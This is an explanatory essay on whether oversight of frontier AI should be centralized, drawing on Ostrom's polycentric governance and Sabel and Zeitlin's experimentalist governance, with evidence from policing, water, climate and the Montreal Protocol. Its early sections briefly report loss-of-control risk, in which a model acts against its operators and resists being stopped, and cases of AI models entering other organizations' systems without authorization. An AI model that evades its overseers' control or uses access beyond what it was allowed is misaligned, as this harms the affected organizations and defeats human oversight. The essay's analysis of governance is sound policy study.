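# Polycentric and Experimentalist Arguments for Decentralized Oversight of Frontier AI

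## What frontier AI oversight is and why its structure is disputed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions in chemistry and carry out long computer tasks on its own, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job each. Few companies build models at this level because training one takes enormous computing power and scarce expertise. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek compete with them.

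Oversight of frontier AI consists of setting rules for its developers, checking what they do, and correcting or stopping them. Companies, private testers, US states, federal agencies, the European Union and the United Nations each do part of this work, and researchers disagree about whether to give it all to one strong authority or leave it spread out. The case for spreading it out draws mainly on two bodies of theory. Elinor and Vincent Ostrom wrote about polycentric governance, in which many formally independent decision-making centers take each other into account. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin wrote about experimentalist governance, a repeated cycle of setting broad goals, giving local bodies discretion in pursuing them, having them report for peer review, and revising the goals and rules.

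### The harms at issue

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier developers, six of them US state bills. All the state bills cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with minimal human control. Most also cover loss of control, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot readily stop it. The current bills set a high threshold for a catastrophe, somewhere above 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation, violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental harm.

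The difference in scope matters for the argument about structure because a regulator who misjudges a manipulative chatbot can usually correct the mistake later, but may not get the chance after misjudging a model that helps somebody build a biological weapon.

Recent events provide some evidence for the risks of both misuse and loss of control. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself. The company later disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without authorization.

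### Five functions

Oversight starts with setting rules. The most common rule requires a safety framework, a developer's written account of the severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them. CSIS found the same four duties in all nine texts: adopt a safety framework, assess each model's risks, reduce those risks, and publish the framework, with redactions if necessary. These rules leave much of the content to the developer.

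Testing means measuring what a model can do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network. The developer knows its model best, but the usual argument for outside testers is that the developer also has the most to gain from a good result. Legislators have not settled whether to require outside tests.

Incident reporting informs an authority of what has gone wrong. The deadline is 72 hours in New York and depends on the incident's severity in California and the EU. Enforcement covers the fines and orders that follow when a developer breaks a rule.

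Stopping a release is the strongest function and the one that governments have been most reluctant to write into law. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 included a duty concerning the full shutdown of dangerous models, but CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The EU does have the power. A European Commission spokesman said on September 11, 2026 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The US federal government achieved part of the same result in June 2026, when it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models.

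These functions don't have to belong to the same body. Someone could want one office to have the power to stop a release and still want ten separate teams to test the model beforehand. Much of the dispute over centralization becomes clearer once the parties say which function they mean.

### Who performs them in December 2026

- Developers write their own safety frameworks and test their own models. On September 29 six companies, the five American developers and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising committee of the board. It creates no new legal duties, as Mascellino noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as formalized self-regulation that leaves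 room for later laws.
- Private evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models and review developers' safety claims, usually with access that the developer has agreed to give.
- US states pass laws that bind developers. California and New York have enacted frontier AI laws, and Illinois approved one in 2026.
- Federal bodies test models by agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release.
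- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Since August 2 it can demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
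- National AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models and advise their governments, but cannot block a release.
- UN bodies inform and convene. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments in 2025, and neither can bind a developer.

Of the bodies on this list, only the AI Office combines the legal powers to inspect a frontier model, punish its developer and take the model off the market, and those powers cover only the EU market. The US government has preferred voluntary arrangements. Under a scheme created by an executive order in June 2026, participating developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The Washington Times (2026) reported that, under the signed text, the scheme cannot be read as a licensing or clearance requirement. CBS News reported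 in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026) that the White House finalized a testing framework in August without publishing it. In mid-September, Congress was still far from passing safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Even a scattered system can concentrate authority in one official. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models the scheme covers and decides whether a given model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centers, with the government still making the final decision.

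### Centralized, fragmented, polycentric

The vocabulary for these arrangements comes largely from the study of international institutions. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) define centralization as the degree to which a single institution houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues. World trade is near the centralized end of the spectrum because the World Trade Organization (WTO) covers most of it. Environmental policy is well toward the other end, with hundreds of agreements and no body in charge of them all.

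Oversight of an issue is fragmented when several bodies handle it and differ in scope, membership and often rules, whether or not they cooperate. It is polycentric when those bodies also adjust to each other, which places it between a single authority and bodies that ignore one another. For example, if three governments each require a report after a serious AI incident, but use different forms and keep the reports to themselves, their oversight is fragmented but not polycentric. It would become polycentric if they agreed on a common form and shared warnings, even though none of them would command the others.

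A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping international institutions on one issue with no hierarchy among them. Cihon and colleagues require at least three institutions, with overlapping membership and the potential for troublesome interactions. Their example of a troublesome interaction involves hydrofluorocarbons. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of these chemicals as a substitute for ozone-destroying substances. But hydrofluorocarbons are also potent greenhouse gases, so success under one treaty worked against the aims of others, and governments needed decades to fix the contradiction.

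How centralized an oversight body is depends on the level at which one looks. The EU's AI Office is a central authority to member states but one overseer among many to a developer in San Francisco. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, contrasts the EU, with its central office, with the United States, which has favored separate rules for separate sectors, and notes that a company faces the same choice when it decides between one team of auditors and an ethicist on every team.

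### Why the structure matters

Two ideas from economics explain why people expect the number of authorities to matter. A collective action problem arises when everyone would gain if everyone contributed, but each party does better by holding back. For example, five developers might all be safer if each spent three more months testing before a release, but a developer that waits alone loses customers to the other four, so nobody waits. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. If a company releases a model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, who had no say in the release.

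The textbook response to both problems is an authority large enough to bind all five developers and be accountable to the hospital as well as the company. By this reasoning, a patchwork of smaller bodies looks worse because each covers only some of the developers or some of the victims. The Ostroms spent much of their careers disputing that inference.

Cihon and colleagues examined how centralized and fragmented institutions had fared in trade, climate, labor and arms control. They weighed six considerations and found that political power and cost favor centralization. The WTO, for example, became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Fragmented institutions cost more because they duplicate staff and meetings. Rich states and large companies can send people to every forum, while poorer states and civil society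 groups have to choose among them. In AI, each body must also compete for the same expensive technical experts.

One argument against a central body is that it can be slow. The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, trade negotiators from 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, but the round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months. A central institution may also fail to adapt when the problem changes, and companies that want to capture it have only one body to lobby. Cihon and colleagues qualify this last point, because powerful actors are also best able to influence many small bodies at once.

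Central bodies also face a trade-off between having many members and having strict rules. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement limited its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. This trade-off may be harder for AI because the states that lead its development are among the most averse to global regulation.

The historical evidence is mixed on the two remaining considerations, forum shopping and coordination. Fragmentation permits forum shopping, in which a party chooses the authority most likely to give the answer it wants. States have used this to weaken rules, and campaigners used it to get a treaty against landmines when the existing forum had stalled. Separate bodies sometimes coordinate without a superior, as when a web of trade treaties grew into the WTO, but that took decades.

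They concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could do better than the existing patchwork, but that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it would block better efforts and, if it failed publicly, discredit later ones. In the meantime, they recommended monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate, and move to fill gaps.

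This is a sensible reading of the record, but it may suggest more evidence than there is. The tariff figures show that bargaining among 125 parties takes longer than bargaining among 19, which is a problem for a global AI treaty but also for any polycentric system that needs many governments to agree. An institution that took a long time to found may still act quickly once it has staff and legal powers. Cihon and colleagues were also writing in 2020 about international governance of AI in general, from autonomous weapons to labor markets. Overseeing a few frontier developers is a much narrower task, closer to the coherent set of issues for which they thought a central body might work. Schiff adds that a central institution with enough capacity can carry out more thorough reforms, even if local institutions update sooner.

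The case for many overseers of frontier AI therefore depends on three claims as well as the general history of institutions. The first is that many bodies adapt faster than one, because each can change its rules without waiting for general agreement. The second is that they try out different rules, so everyone can compare the results and copy what works. The third is that they correct errors, because one overseer may catch a danger that another has missed.

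Frontier AI strains all of these. Models change within months, so the technology may be different by the time anyone has measured a rule's effects, though this speed is also a problem for a slow central agency. Some of the harms are irreversible, and trial and error works only if people can recover from the errors. There are also few developers, so governments that try rival rules are not running independent experiments, and a single company that withholds information can leave several overseers ignorant at once. A central authority could monitor so few companies more easily, but they could also lobby it more easily.

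## Polycentric governance: the Ostroms' idea and its evidence

The Ostroms' idea began as a defense of fragmented local government in American cities. In the 1950s a metropolitan area typically contained many towns, counties and special districts, each providing some of the public services. Many scholars called this chaos and wanted one government for each area. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied in 1961 that the arrangement might be productive, and that researchers should test whether it was. Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife, did much of that testing. She received the Nobel prize in economics in 2009 for her research on how people govern shared resources.

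### The 1961 definition

The 1961 article describes a polycentric system as having "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other", a passage Ostrom (2010) quotes in *Beyond Markets and States*, the published version of her Nobel lecture. Formal independence means that each center has the legal right to make its own decisions. The three authors left researchers to establish case by case whether the centers are also independent in practice. For example, a town may have the legal right to run its own water supply and still depend on a neighbor's reservoir.

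Independent centers function as a system to the extent that they take each other into account. They may compete for residents, sign contracts, cooperate, or "have recourse to central mechanisms to resolve conflicts", for instance by going to court. Polycentricity is therefore compatible with some central authority, though people often take it to mean there is none. A court that can bind two quarreling towns has central authority over their dispute. Vincent Ostrom made the point more firmly in 1972, when he described independent elements adjusting to one another "within a general system of rules".

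A system therefore needs more than many authorities to be polycentric. In *Polycentricity in Global Governance*, McGinnis (2016), who worked with the Ostroms for 27 years, grades systems by how polycentric they are. A system that only has many authorities with overlapping jurisdictions is fragmented. It becomes "proto-polycentric" when the authorities adjust to each other and people can easily create, join or leave institutions. McGinnis calls a system fully polycentric only if it also produces an overall order and works efficiently at every scale.

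If the definition requires good results, polycentric systems succeed by definition and no evidence could count against them. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023) note in *Empirical research on polycentric governance* that scholars still disagree about whether to include results. Comparing many overseers with one requires a definition that leaves results out, like the one in the 1961 paper.

### Water and police

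The early evidence came from California's water supply in the 1960s. Elinor Ostrom studied a coastal groundwater basin where users were pumping so much water that seawater was seeping in. Water companies, city utilities, oil companies and residents argued over who was to blame. They met every month in a private association, faced each other in court, and eventually went to the legislature and the voters to create a special district to replenish the basin. No single authority over them all managed the water, but they used central institutions when they needed them.

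From this and similar studies, Ostrom concluded that such arrangements could be productive because smaller cities kept better track of costs and performance than large ones. Residents who disliked a service could also move, and a community could buy the service from a larger producer and switch producers if it was dissatisfied. Moving does little for potential victims of frontier AI, since someone could use a model to help attack a power grid from anywhere.

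The police studies were more systematic. National commissions in the late 1960s and early 1970s had proposed cutting the number of police agencies in metropolitan areas, by as much as 90 percent in one version. According to Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker's *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (1976), the commissions cited no evidence for any of their major recommendations. From 1970, Ostrom's group compared neighborhoods that were similar in housing, income, age and race but whose police were organized differently. They surveyed residents to measure performance and estimated what each neighborhood's police cost.

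Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, two poor, predominantly Black suburbs of Chicago, had 20 and 9 police officers, many of them part-time. Ostrom reports in *On Righteousness, Evidence, and Reform* that these officers performed at least as well as Chicago's large professional force in similar city neighborhoods, where Chicago spent 14 times as much per resident. In St. Louis, her group compared 29 agencies and found no positive relationship between recruits' training and several measures of performance. Across all the matched studies, which also covered Indianapolis, Grand Rapids and Nashville, the researchers never found a large centralized department that outperformed smaller ones on multiple indicators.

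A larger study then mapped who provided which police services in 80 metropolitan areas. Ostrom and colleagues sampled these from 200 areas that each had fewer than 1.5 million people and lay within a single state, which excluded the biggest cities. They examined three services that citizens receive directly (patrol, traffic control and criminal investigation) and four that police agencies rely on (radio communications, pre-trial detention, recruit training and crime laboratories).

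Small departments put a larger share of their officers on the street. At 10 p.m., the median municipal department with 5 to 20 full-time officers had between a fifth and a quarter of them on the street, while the median department with more than 150 had about an eighth. The researchers found almost none of the wasteful duplication that critics had expected. For example, a town's police might patrol from 8 a.m. to midnight, and the county sheriff would cover the night. About nine in ten agencies gave or received emergency help across their boundaries, often without a formal agreement.

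By contrast, only 83 laboratories served all 80 areas, and state agencies ran nearly half of them. Few departments had their own, because the equipment was expensive and a specialist could serve many customers. *Policing as a Multi-Firm Industry* (Parks and Ostrom, 1984) compared efficiency by relating spending to crimes cleared by an arrest and to the patrol units a department could deploy. The group's work on efficiency favored areas where many agencies delivered direct services, but also areas where only a few producers supplied radio communications and laboratory analysis.

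In *Local Government Service Delivery Structures*, Parks and Ostrom (1980) describe two opposing effects that could explain this pattern. A larger organization can divide its labor more finely and spread the cost of equipment. But it also suffers more from control loss, because staff pass upward the reports that flatter them and orders become distorted on the way down. To see which effect is stronger, they modeled a department's output as the product of four inputs (patrol officers, other officers, civilian staff and cars), each raised to a power. With other conditions held constant, if the four powers sum to more than 1, doubling every input more than doubles the output, so a larger department is more efficient. If they sum to less than 1, a smaller one is. The best size can therefore differ from service to service.

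This evidence partly supports and partly weakens the case for decentralized oversight of frontier AI. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities requires costly computing power and scarce experts, so it resembles laboratory work more than patrol. Residents could also judge a patrol from experience, but a public survey would not reveal that an evaluator had missed a biological risk.

The police findings are also in some doubt. Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2015), in *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, contrast them with later research which found that community policing, in which officers work closely with a neighborhood's residents, has been generally ineffective. This weakens one popular lesson from the studies. It weakens the comparison of department sizes less, because departments of any size can adopt or neglect community policing.

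### From cities to the climate

Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, applied the idea to climate change and disputed, on several grounds, the view that only an enforceable treaty could work. Many analysts had drawn that conclusion from the standard theory of collective action, which predicts that nobody will pay to cut greenhouse gas emissions unless an outside authority compels them.

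Elinor Ostrom began with the benefits of cutting emissions, which arise at several scales. A family that insulates its house spends less on heating, and a city that reduces traffic gets cleaner air. Both have a reason to act even if the rest of the world does nothing.

Her next premise was that people accept burdens when they trust most others to do their part, and that this trust develops more easily in small and medium-sized groups. Field studies and experiments had found free riding, but they had also found that a surprising number of such groups cooperated. Ostrom admitted that the atmosphere is far larger than the commons in those studies, and she suggested linking the smaller units through information networks.

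She also thought it reckless to wait for a treaty, because negotiations might take many years while emissions continued. The same cities, companies and households would have to change their behavior under a treaty anyway, so an early start would not be wasted.

Finally, people can learn what works from varied efforts, provided that somebody measures the results. For example, ten US states were auctioning emission permits. Representatives of 18 large cities met in London in 2005 to discuss what cities could do, and looked at the results of London's charge on drivers. Oberlin College tried several ways of motivating students in its dormitories and cut the dormitories' electricity use by 32 percent.

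Ostrom conceded five hazards:

- **Leakage:** a polluting activity moves to a place with weaker rules.
- **Inconsistent policies:** a clean technology that fits the rules in only a few regions may never find a large enough market.
- **Inadequate certification:** unqualified consultants approve projects that may not reduce emissions.
- **Gaming:** companies exploit the way a scheme hands out rewards. Almost 30 percent of the credits in one carbon market came from destroying a by-product of refrigerant manufacture. Producers could earn nearly twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, and some appeared to be making the gas in order to destroy it.
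- **Free riding:** some governments and companies let others bear the cost.

Elinor Ostrom supported a treaty but rejected the belief that nothing useful could happen until there was one. She called it a major step that leaders should take as soon as they could agree, and expected some of these hazards to persist under it. In cities, too, she had found that effective government included large units alongside small ones.

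The results Ostrom could cite in 2010 were modest. The mayors of 1,026 US cities had pledged to cut emissions by at least 5 percent from 1990 levels, and the EU members that had signed the Kyoto Protocol had cut carbon dioxide emissions by 2 percent by 2005. She acknowledged that these efforts together had not yet produced a major reduction worldwide. Global emissions are higher now than when she wrote, so the scattered efforts have not been enough. It is harder to tell whether they did better than waiting would have, because nobody can observe the alternative.

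### How polycentric systems go wrong

Research on polycentric governance has multiplied since then, most often on water and climate. Baldwin and colleagues collected 179 empirical articles from 2006 to 2020 and examined the findings of the 112 that studied polycentric governance most directly. Many found that it improved the use of natural resources or the ability to adapt, often only where the separate bodies had effective ways to coordinate. Others found that it was ineffective, adapted badly or harmed outsiders. Nearly a dozen studies reported experimentation and learning, but at least five warned that neither happens automatically. At least a dozen reported higher costs of reaching and maintaining agreements.

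A more basic weakness is that most of the studies covered two years or less, so they can't show whether a system keeps adapting over decades, which is the main benefit its supporters expect. Baldwin and colleagues found no study that directly tested whether successful adjustments accumulate into a useful stock of options. Their sample was also mostly case studies, many of which gave too little context to allow comparison. This record gives no general reason to prefer either many authorities or a single one.

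The few longer studies suggest that change depends on feedback from people who dislike the results and press for new arrangements. Baldwin and colleagues built a framework around this feedback loop. In it, context shapes how the governing bodies operate, which produces outcomes, and reactions to those outcomes alter the bodies or their context. The loop can fail if the people who suffer have no influence, or if a danger produces no visible harm until it is too late.

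McGinnis describes how such systems deteriorate. People build them piece by piece, wherever a group manages to organize, so gaps are inevitable. Groups that succeed early can change the rules in their favor. Old arrangements survive alongside new ones, and the system grows more complicated, which gives insiders an advantage over newcomers. Networks of incumbents come to dominate particular policy areas and resist interference. Coordination is hardest at the highest levels, and nobody pursues any one goal consistently across the whole system.

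These tendencies have remedies. A group that is deadlocked at one level can appeal to an authority at another, and a newcomer shut out of one forum can organize in another. McGinnis also discusses Vincent Ostrom's larger hope that polycentric markets, courts, politics and science would compensate for each other's failures. Taken far enough, this idea becomes hard to test, because a defender can answer any failure by saying that the system wasn't polycentric enough.

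McGinnis thought the approach suited climate policy partly because no single authority could plausibly monopolize climate policy. With no powerful superior to appeal to, the existing actors have to find ways to work together. Frontier AI fits this description less well. It has few developers, and the US government has jurisdiction over the main American ones and could impose a good deal of central control.

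### Which AI safety efforts add up

Ostrom's climate argument depends on the physical fact that each ton of carbon dioxide a city doesn't emit is a ton less in the atmosphere, even if other cities cut nothing. Leakage may cancel some of the gain. AI safety has no single unit like this, and different efforts combine in different ways.

Defensive work adds up much as emission cuts do. Each repaired software flaw leaves attackers one fewer to use, and each hospital that secures its network protects its own patients. The organization doing the work also gets much of the benefit, as the family with the insulated house does.

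Having many groups try different things can work even better when the goal is knowledge, so long as they share what they learn. If one laboratory in ten finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, all developers can use it, and the nine failures don't reduce its value.

The risk of accidents is partly additive. Suppose that five developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of losing control of a model with disastrous results, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. If one developer halves its risk, the total falls to about 8.7 percent, so one developer's care helps even if the others do nothing. But if four developers eliminate their risk while the fifth lets its own rise to 10 percent, the total is 10 percent, slightly worse than at the start. The numbers are invented, but the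 example shows that the total risk can't fall below that of the least careful developer, however careful the others are.

Withholding a dangerous capability is the hardest case. If four developers refuse to release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and a fifth puts an equivalent model on the internet for anyone to download, the four have delayed access to the capability but haven't kept it from anyone. The delay may be valuable if defenders use the time. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, since the result depends on the worst performer. Securing a model against theft is also a weakest-link problem when several companies hold equivalent models.

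Ostrom's premise about local benefits also holds less well for larger harms. A developer gains customers by making its product reliable, so it has its own reasons to fix everyday faults. But it gets little of the benefit from preventing an epidemic, because most of that benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. Developers are therefore likely to put the least voluntary effort into preventing the largest potential harms.

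Ostrom's argument against waiting is the one that applies best to frontier AI. Congress is far from passing safety rules and no treaty binds the developers, so a state or company that can reduce a risk today has good reason to do it. Supporters of a strong central regulator can accept this and still want one, much as Ostrom accepted the need for a climate treaty. They may still worry that McGinnis's early winners could use interim arrangements to block better ones later.

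### Mutual adjustment among today's overseers

Frontier AI has many formally independent centers of decision. California can't give orders to the European Commission, and neither can direct the UK's AI Security Institute. In practice, private evaluators and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are less independent than their legal status implies, because they rely on developers' consent. Entering the field is also hard, because a new evaluator needs scarce experts and a willing developer.

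The best sign of mutual adjustment is the similarity between the laws. All nine rules and proposals that CSIS compared contain the same four duties, which suggests that lawmakers have been reading each other's texts, though the same advisers and lobbyists may also have influenced all of them. A developer can therefore prepare one safety framework and adapt it for several authorities. Incident reporting rules are less aligned, since their deadlines still differ.

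Secrecy makes it harder for overseers to adjust to one another. The White House did not publish its testing framework, so officials in Brussels or Sacramento who wanted to build on its tests, or avoid repeating them, would have to ask for a private briefing. The police agencies of the 1970s could divide the day between them because each knew when the other was on patrol. AI overseers can't divide their work this way unless they know which models the others have tested and for which dangers.

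The United States and the EU each have central mechanisms for resolving internal conflicts. American courts can decide whether a state law conflicts with a federal one, and Congress can displace state laws. EU courts can review the Commission's actions. No comparable body could settle a dispute between the two over a frontier model. The US export directive on two Anthropic models, for example, affected people in Europe who had no say in it.

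On McGinnis's scale, American and European oversight each look at least partly proto-polycentric, but the relationship between them is closer to fragmentation. A shared format for incident reports and an exchange of test results would make that relationship more polycentric without creating a new authority. The two governments would still have to accept a common arbiter to settle disputes over whether a model is too dangerous to release.

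## Experimentalist governance: Sabel and Zeitlin's cycle of trial and review

Experimentalist governance requires authorities to compare their results. The Ostroms' theory does not oblige one authority to learn from another, so two neighboring towns can run their water supplies differently for decades and never compare results.

The idea began in American constitutional law. In *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, Dorf and Sabel (1998) argued that national problems had become too varied and changeable for Congress or expert agencies to settle with precise rules. They proposed giving local governments broad freedom to set goals and choose means, while regional and national bodies required them to share what they learned. Federal agencies would base their standards on the best practice they could find, using information that regulated parties supplied in return for the freedom to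 experiment. Dorf and Sabel saw early versions of this in child protection, community policing and the regulation of nuclear power plants.

Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin then found the same pattern in Europe. EU governments wanted a single market but had different laws and traditions, and uniform rules often proved unworkable. According to *Learning from Difference* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2007), the governments developed a new way of making rules between the mid-1980s and 2000, more or less independently in fields such as electricity, drug authorization and employment policy. Sabel later worked with the law professor Gráinne de Búrca and the political scientist Robert Keohane to extend the idea to international institutions.

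### The four steps

Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define the method as a cycle:

1. Central and local bodies, together with outsiders who have a stake in the matter, agree on broad goals and on ways to measure progress. This produces a provisional framework. For example, an EU water law of 2000 replaced seven detailed directives with the goal of "good water status" by 2015, and left officials to work out later how to assess it.
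2. Local bodies, such as national ministries or regulators, pursue the goals as they see fit. This produces a range of different policies in operation.
3. The local bodies report regularly on their performance, and their peers compare the results with those of other approaches. This produces a record of what has worked, where, and why. In telecommunications, a national regulator must send the European Commission and its counterparts any draft measure that could affect the single market. If it then rejects a Commission recommendation, it has to explain why.
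4. The parties that set the goals revise them in light of the review, along with the measures and the decision-making procedures. They may bring in newcomers whose views have proved necessary. This produces a new framework, and the cycle starts again.

De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, count five steps because they list the initial discussion of the problem separately.

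Sabel and Zeitlin treat the steps as functions that different institutions could perform. One body may perform several functions, or several bodies may share one. Their definition therefore requires that someone perform each function but doesn't specify the number of overseers.

Peer review also changes what it means to hold an official accountable. A legislature normally gives an agency instructions and then checks whether the agency obeyed. This fails if the legislature doesn't know what to ask for. In the experimentalist cycle, officials must justify their choices to people who face similar problems and know enough to recognize a bad excuse. This should also lead officials to report more honestly, because subordinates judged on obedience will report that they followed the rules even when the rules do no good. Parks and Ostrom described a similar distortion in large police departments.

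### Uncertainty, dispersed power and the penalty default

Sabel and Zeitlin expect the cycle to be possible under strategic uncertainty and dispersed power. Strategic uncertainty means that policymakers recognize they don't know how to achieve their goals. Power is dispersed when no single party can impose its preferred solution without taking the others' views into account.

If someone already knew the solution, writing it into a rule and enforcing it would be quicker than trial and review. A party that could impose its own solution would have little reason to review everyone else's. When no one knows the solution or can impose one, the parties can't be sure which arrangement would serve them best, so they can more easily stop fighting over who gets what and search for answers together.

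This reasoning explains why parties might agree to experiment, but it doesn't show that they will find good answers. Sabel and Zeitlin wrote in 2007 that they could not comprehensively assess the European institutions' effectiveness from the available evidence. They mainly described how the designers meant the institutions to work.

Parties may also stall, or submit reports that flatter them. The remedy is a penalty default, an outcome that all parties dislike and that an authority imposes if they do not cooperate. Sabel and Zeitlin took the term from Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, who used it in 1989 for certain rules of contract law. Suppose the law makes a seller liable only for losses it could have foreseen. A buyer who would lose an unusual amount from a late delivery must then disclose this or bear the loss. Most buyers and sellers might not have chosen this rule, but it brings out the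 information they need to negotiate a better one. Sabel and Zeitlin extend the idea from single contracts to continuing regulation, where the threatened outcome gives parties a reason to share information and keep revising their rules.

Tuna fishing shows how much information such a threat can produce. In the eastern Pacific, dolphins swim above schools of tuna, and many drowned in the nets. An international fisheries commission began placing observers on boats in 1976, but few boats took part. In 1984 the United States began requiring countries that exported tuna to it to show that their regulation of their fleets was comparable to its own, and it accepted participation in the observer program as proof. De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2013), in *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance*, report that between 1985 and 1986, the first year of reliable observation, the estimate of dolphins killed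 by non-US fleets rose from 40,000 to 112,000. The program also revealed that crews could save many dolphins by using simple equipment and avoiding practices such as setting nets at sundown.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known case in this literature is the Montreal Protocol. Scientists warned in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned them as aerosol propellants, but efforts to get international controls failed for about a decade. By the mid-1980s the evidence was much stronger, and included a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Supporters of a treaty could also plausibly say that the United States might otherwise restrict trade on its own, which led hesitant governments to negotiate. The protocol opened for signature in 1987 and came into force in 1989.

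The governments agreed that CFCs and halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, threatened the ozone layer, but they disagreed about the size of the risk and whether industry could find substitutes. So they adopted an initial schedule of cuts and committed to reassessing it every four years with advice from expert panels. Each country had to report its annual production, imports and exports of the controlled chemicals. Developing countries could delay their cuts, and rich countries paid into a fund to help them.

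Technical committees for sectors such as solvents, refrigerants and fire extinguishers did much of the practical work. Their members came from regulators, standard-setting bodies and the industries that used the chemicals. Chemical producers could join the working groups but not the committees, a rule meant to reduce the risk of capture. The committees decided whether substitutes were feasible, and they could exempt an essential use or allow more time. When a committee refused an exemption, it had to explain its reasons in detail and show how to manage without the chemical.

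The committees found solutions that the main companies had missed. The solvents committee learned that AT&T and a small firm had developed a way to clean circuit boards with terpenes, chemicals that electronics companies and large CFC producers had ignored. On a site visit, its experts saw a German machine that reduced the need for cleaning by soldering in a controlled atmosphere. User companies agreed to buy the machine and exchanged reports on improvements to it. The halons committee, made up mostly of firefighting experts, found that people could test extinguishing systems without releasing halons.

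The protocol's secretariat had only six to eight program officers and little or no authority to give orders. It mostly collected information and passed it on. Abram and Antonia Chayes, two leading supporters of the protocol, had expected such a treaty to need a strong central staff.

Although the secretariat was small, the center still had power. The member governments could jointly add chemicals to the list and tighten the controls. They tightly restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and the EU threatened sanctions against members that failed to report their data. De Búrca and colleagues consider such threats indispensable in the early years.

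The protocol is widely regarded as one of the most successful environmental agreements, so the case is good evidence that the cycle can work on a global danger. The cycle's share of that success is harder to determine, because the schedule of cuts, the trade restrictions and the fund all contributed, and a conventional treaty could have contained them too. Industry also found substitutes, which no procedure can guarantee. And the protocol was better at protecting the ozone layer than the climate, as the trouble with hydrofluorocarbons showed.

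### What the center does

De Búrca and colleagues share Ostrom's view that local knowledge is indispensable and that solutions imposed from the center often fail. In Ostrom's cases of shared resources, this knowledge often stays unspoken, and users play tit for tat, cooperating with those who cooperate. Experimentalism, by contrast, requires local bodies to explain their choices and usually to justify the results by agreed measures.

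They also differ on the center, which is almost absent from Ostrom's successful cases. In experimentalist governance, the center has a permanent role. It pools information, organizes peer review and can sometimes invoke a penalty default.

This contrast is a little too sharp. Ostrom's Californian water users relied on central institutions, and she wanted somebody to measure the results of local climate efforts. But of the two, only an experimentalist system needs somebody whose job is to compare results.

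Experimentalism therefore includes a central authority, so it does not support a patchwork of unconnected overseers. Sabel and Zeitlin give EU institutions the job of issuing authoritative frameworks and overseeing their enforcement. In their view, the most successful arrangements combine local experiments with central coordination. They disagree with supporters of a strong regulator mainly about whether the center should write the detailed rules itself.

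### When it is likely to work

De Búrca and colleagues propose four conditions for success, which they present as hypotheses for further study:

- Governments are unable to write a comprehensive set of rules and monitor compliance effectively.
- Governments agree on basic principles.
- Groups outside government help to set the agenda or solve the problems. In the ozone case these included both campaigners and companies.
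- The key parties are willing to cooperate, or somebody can threaten them with a penalty default. A consumer boycott or a widely held norm can sometimes do the job of a government sanction.

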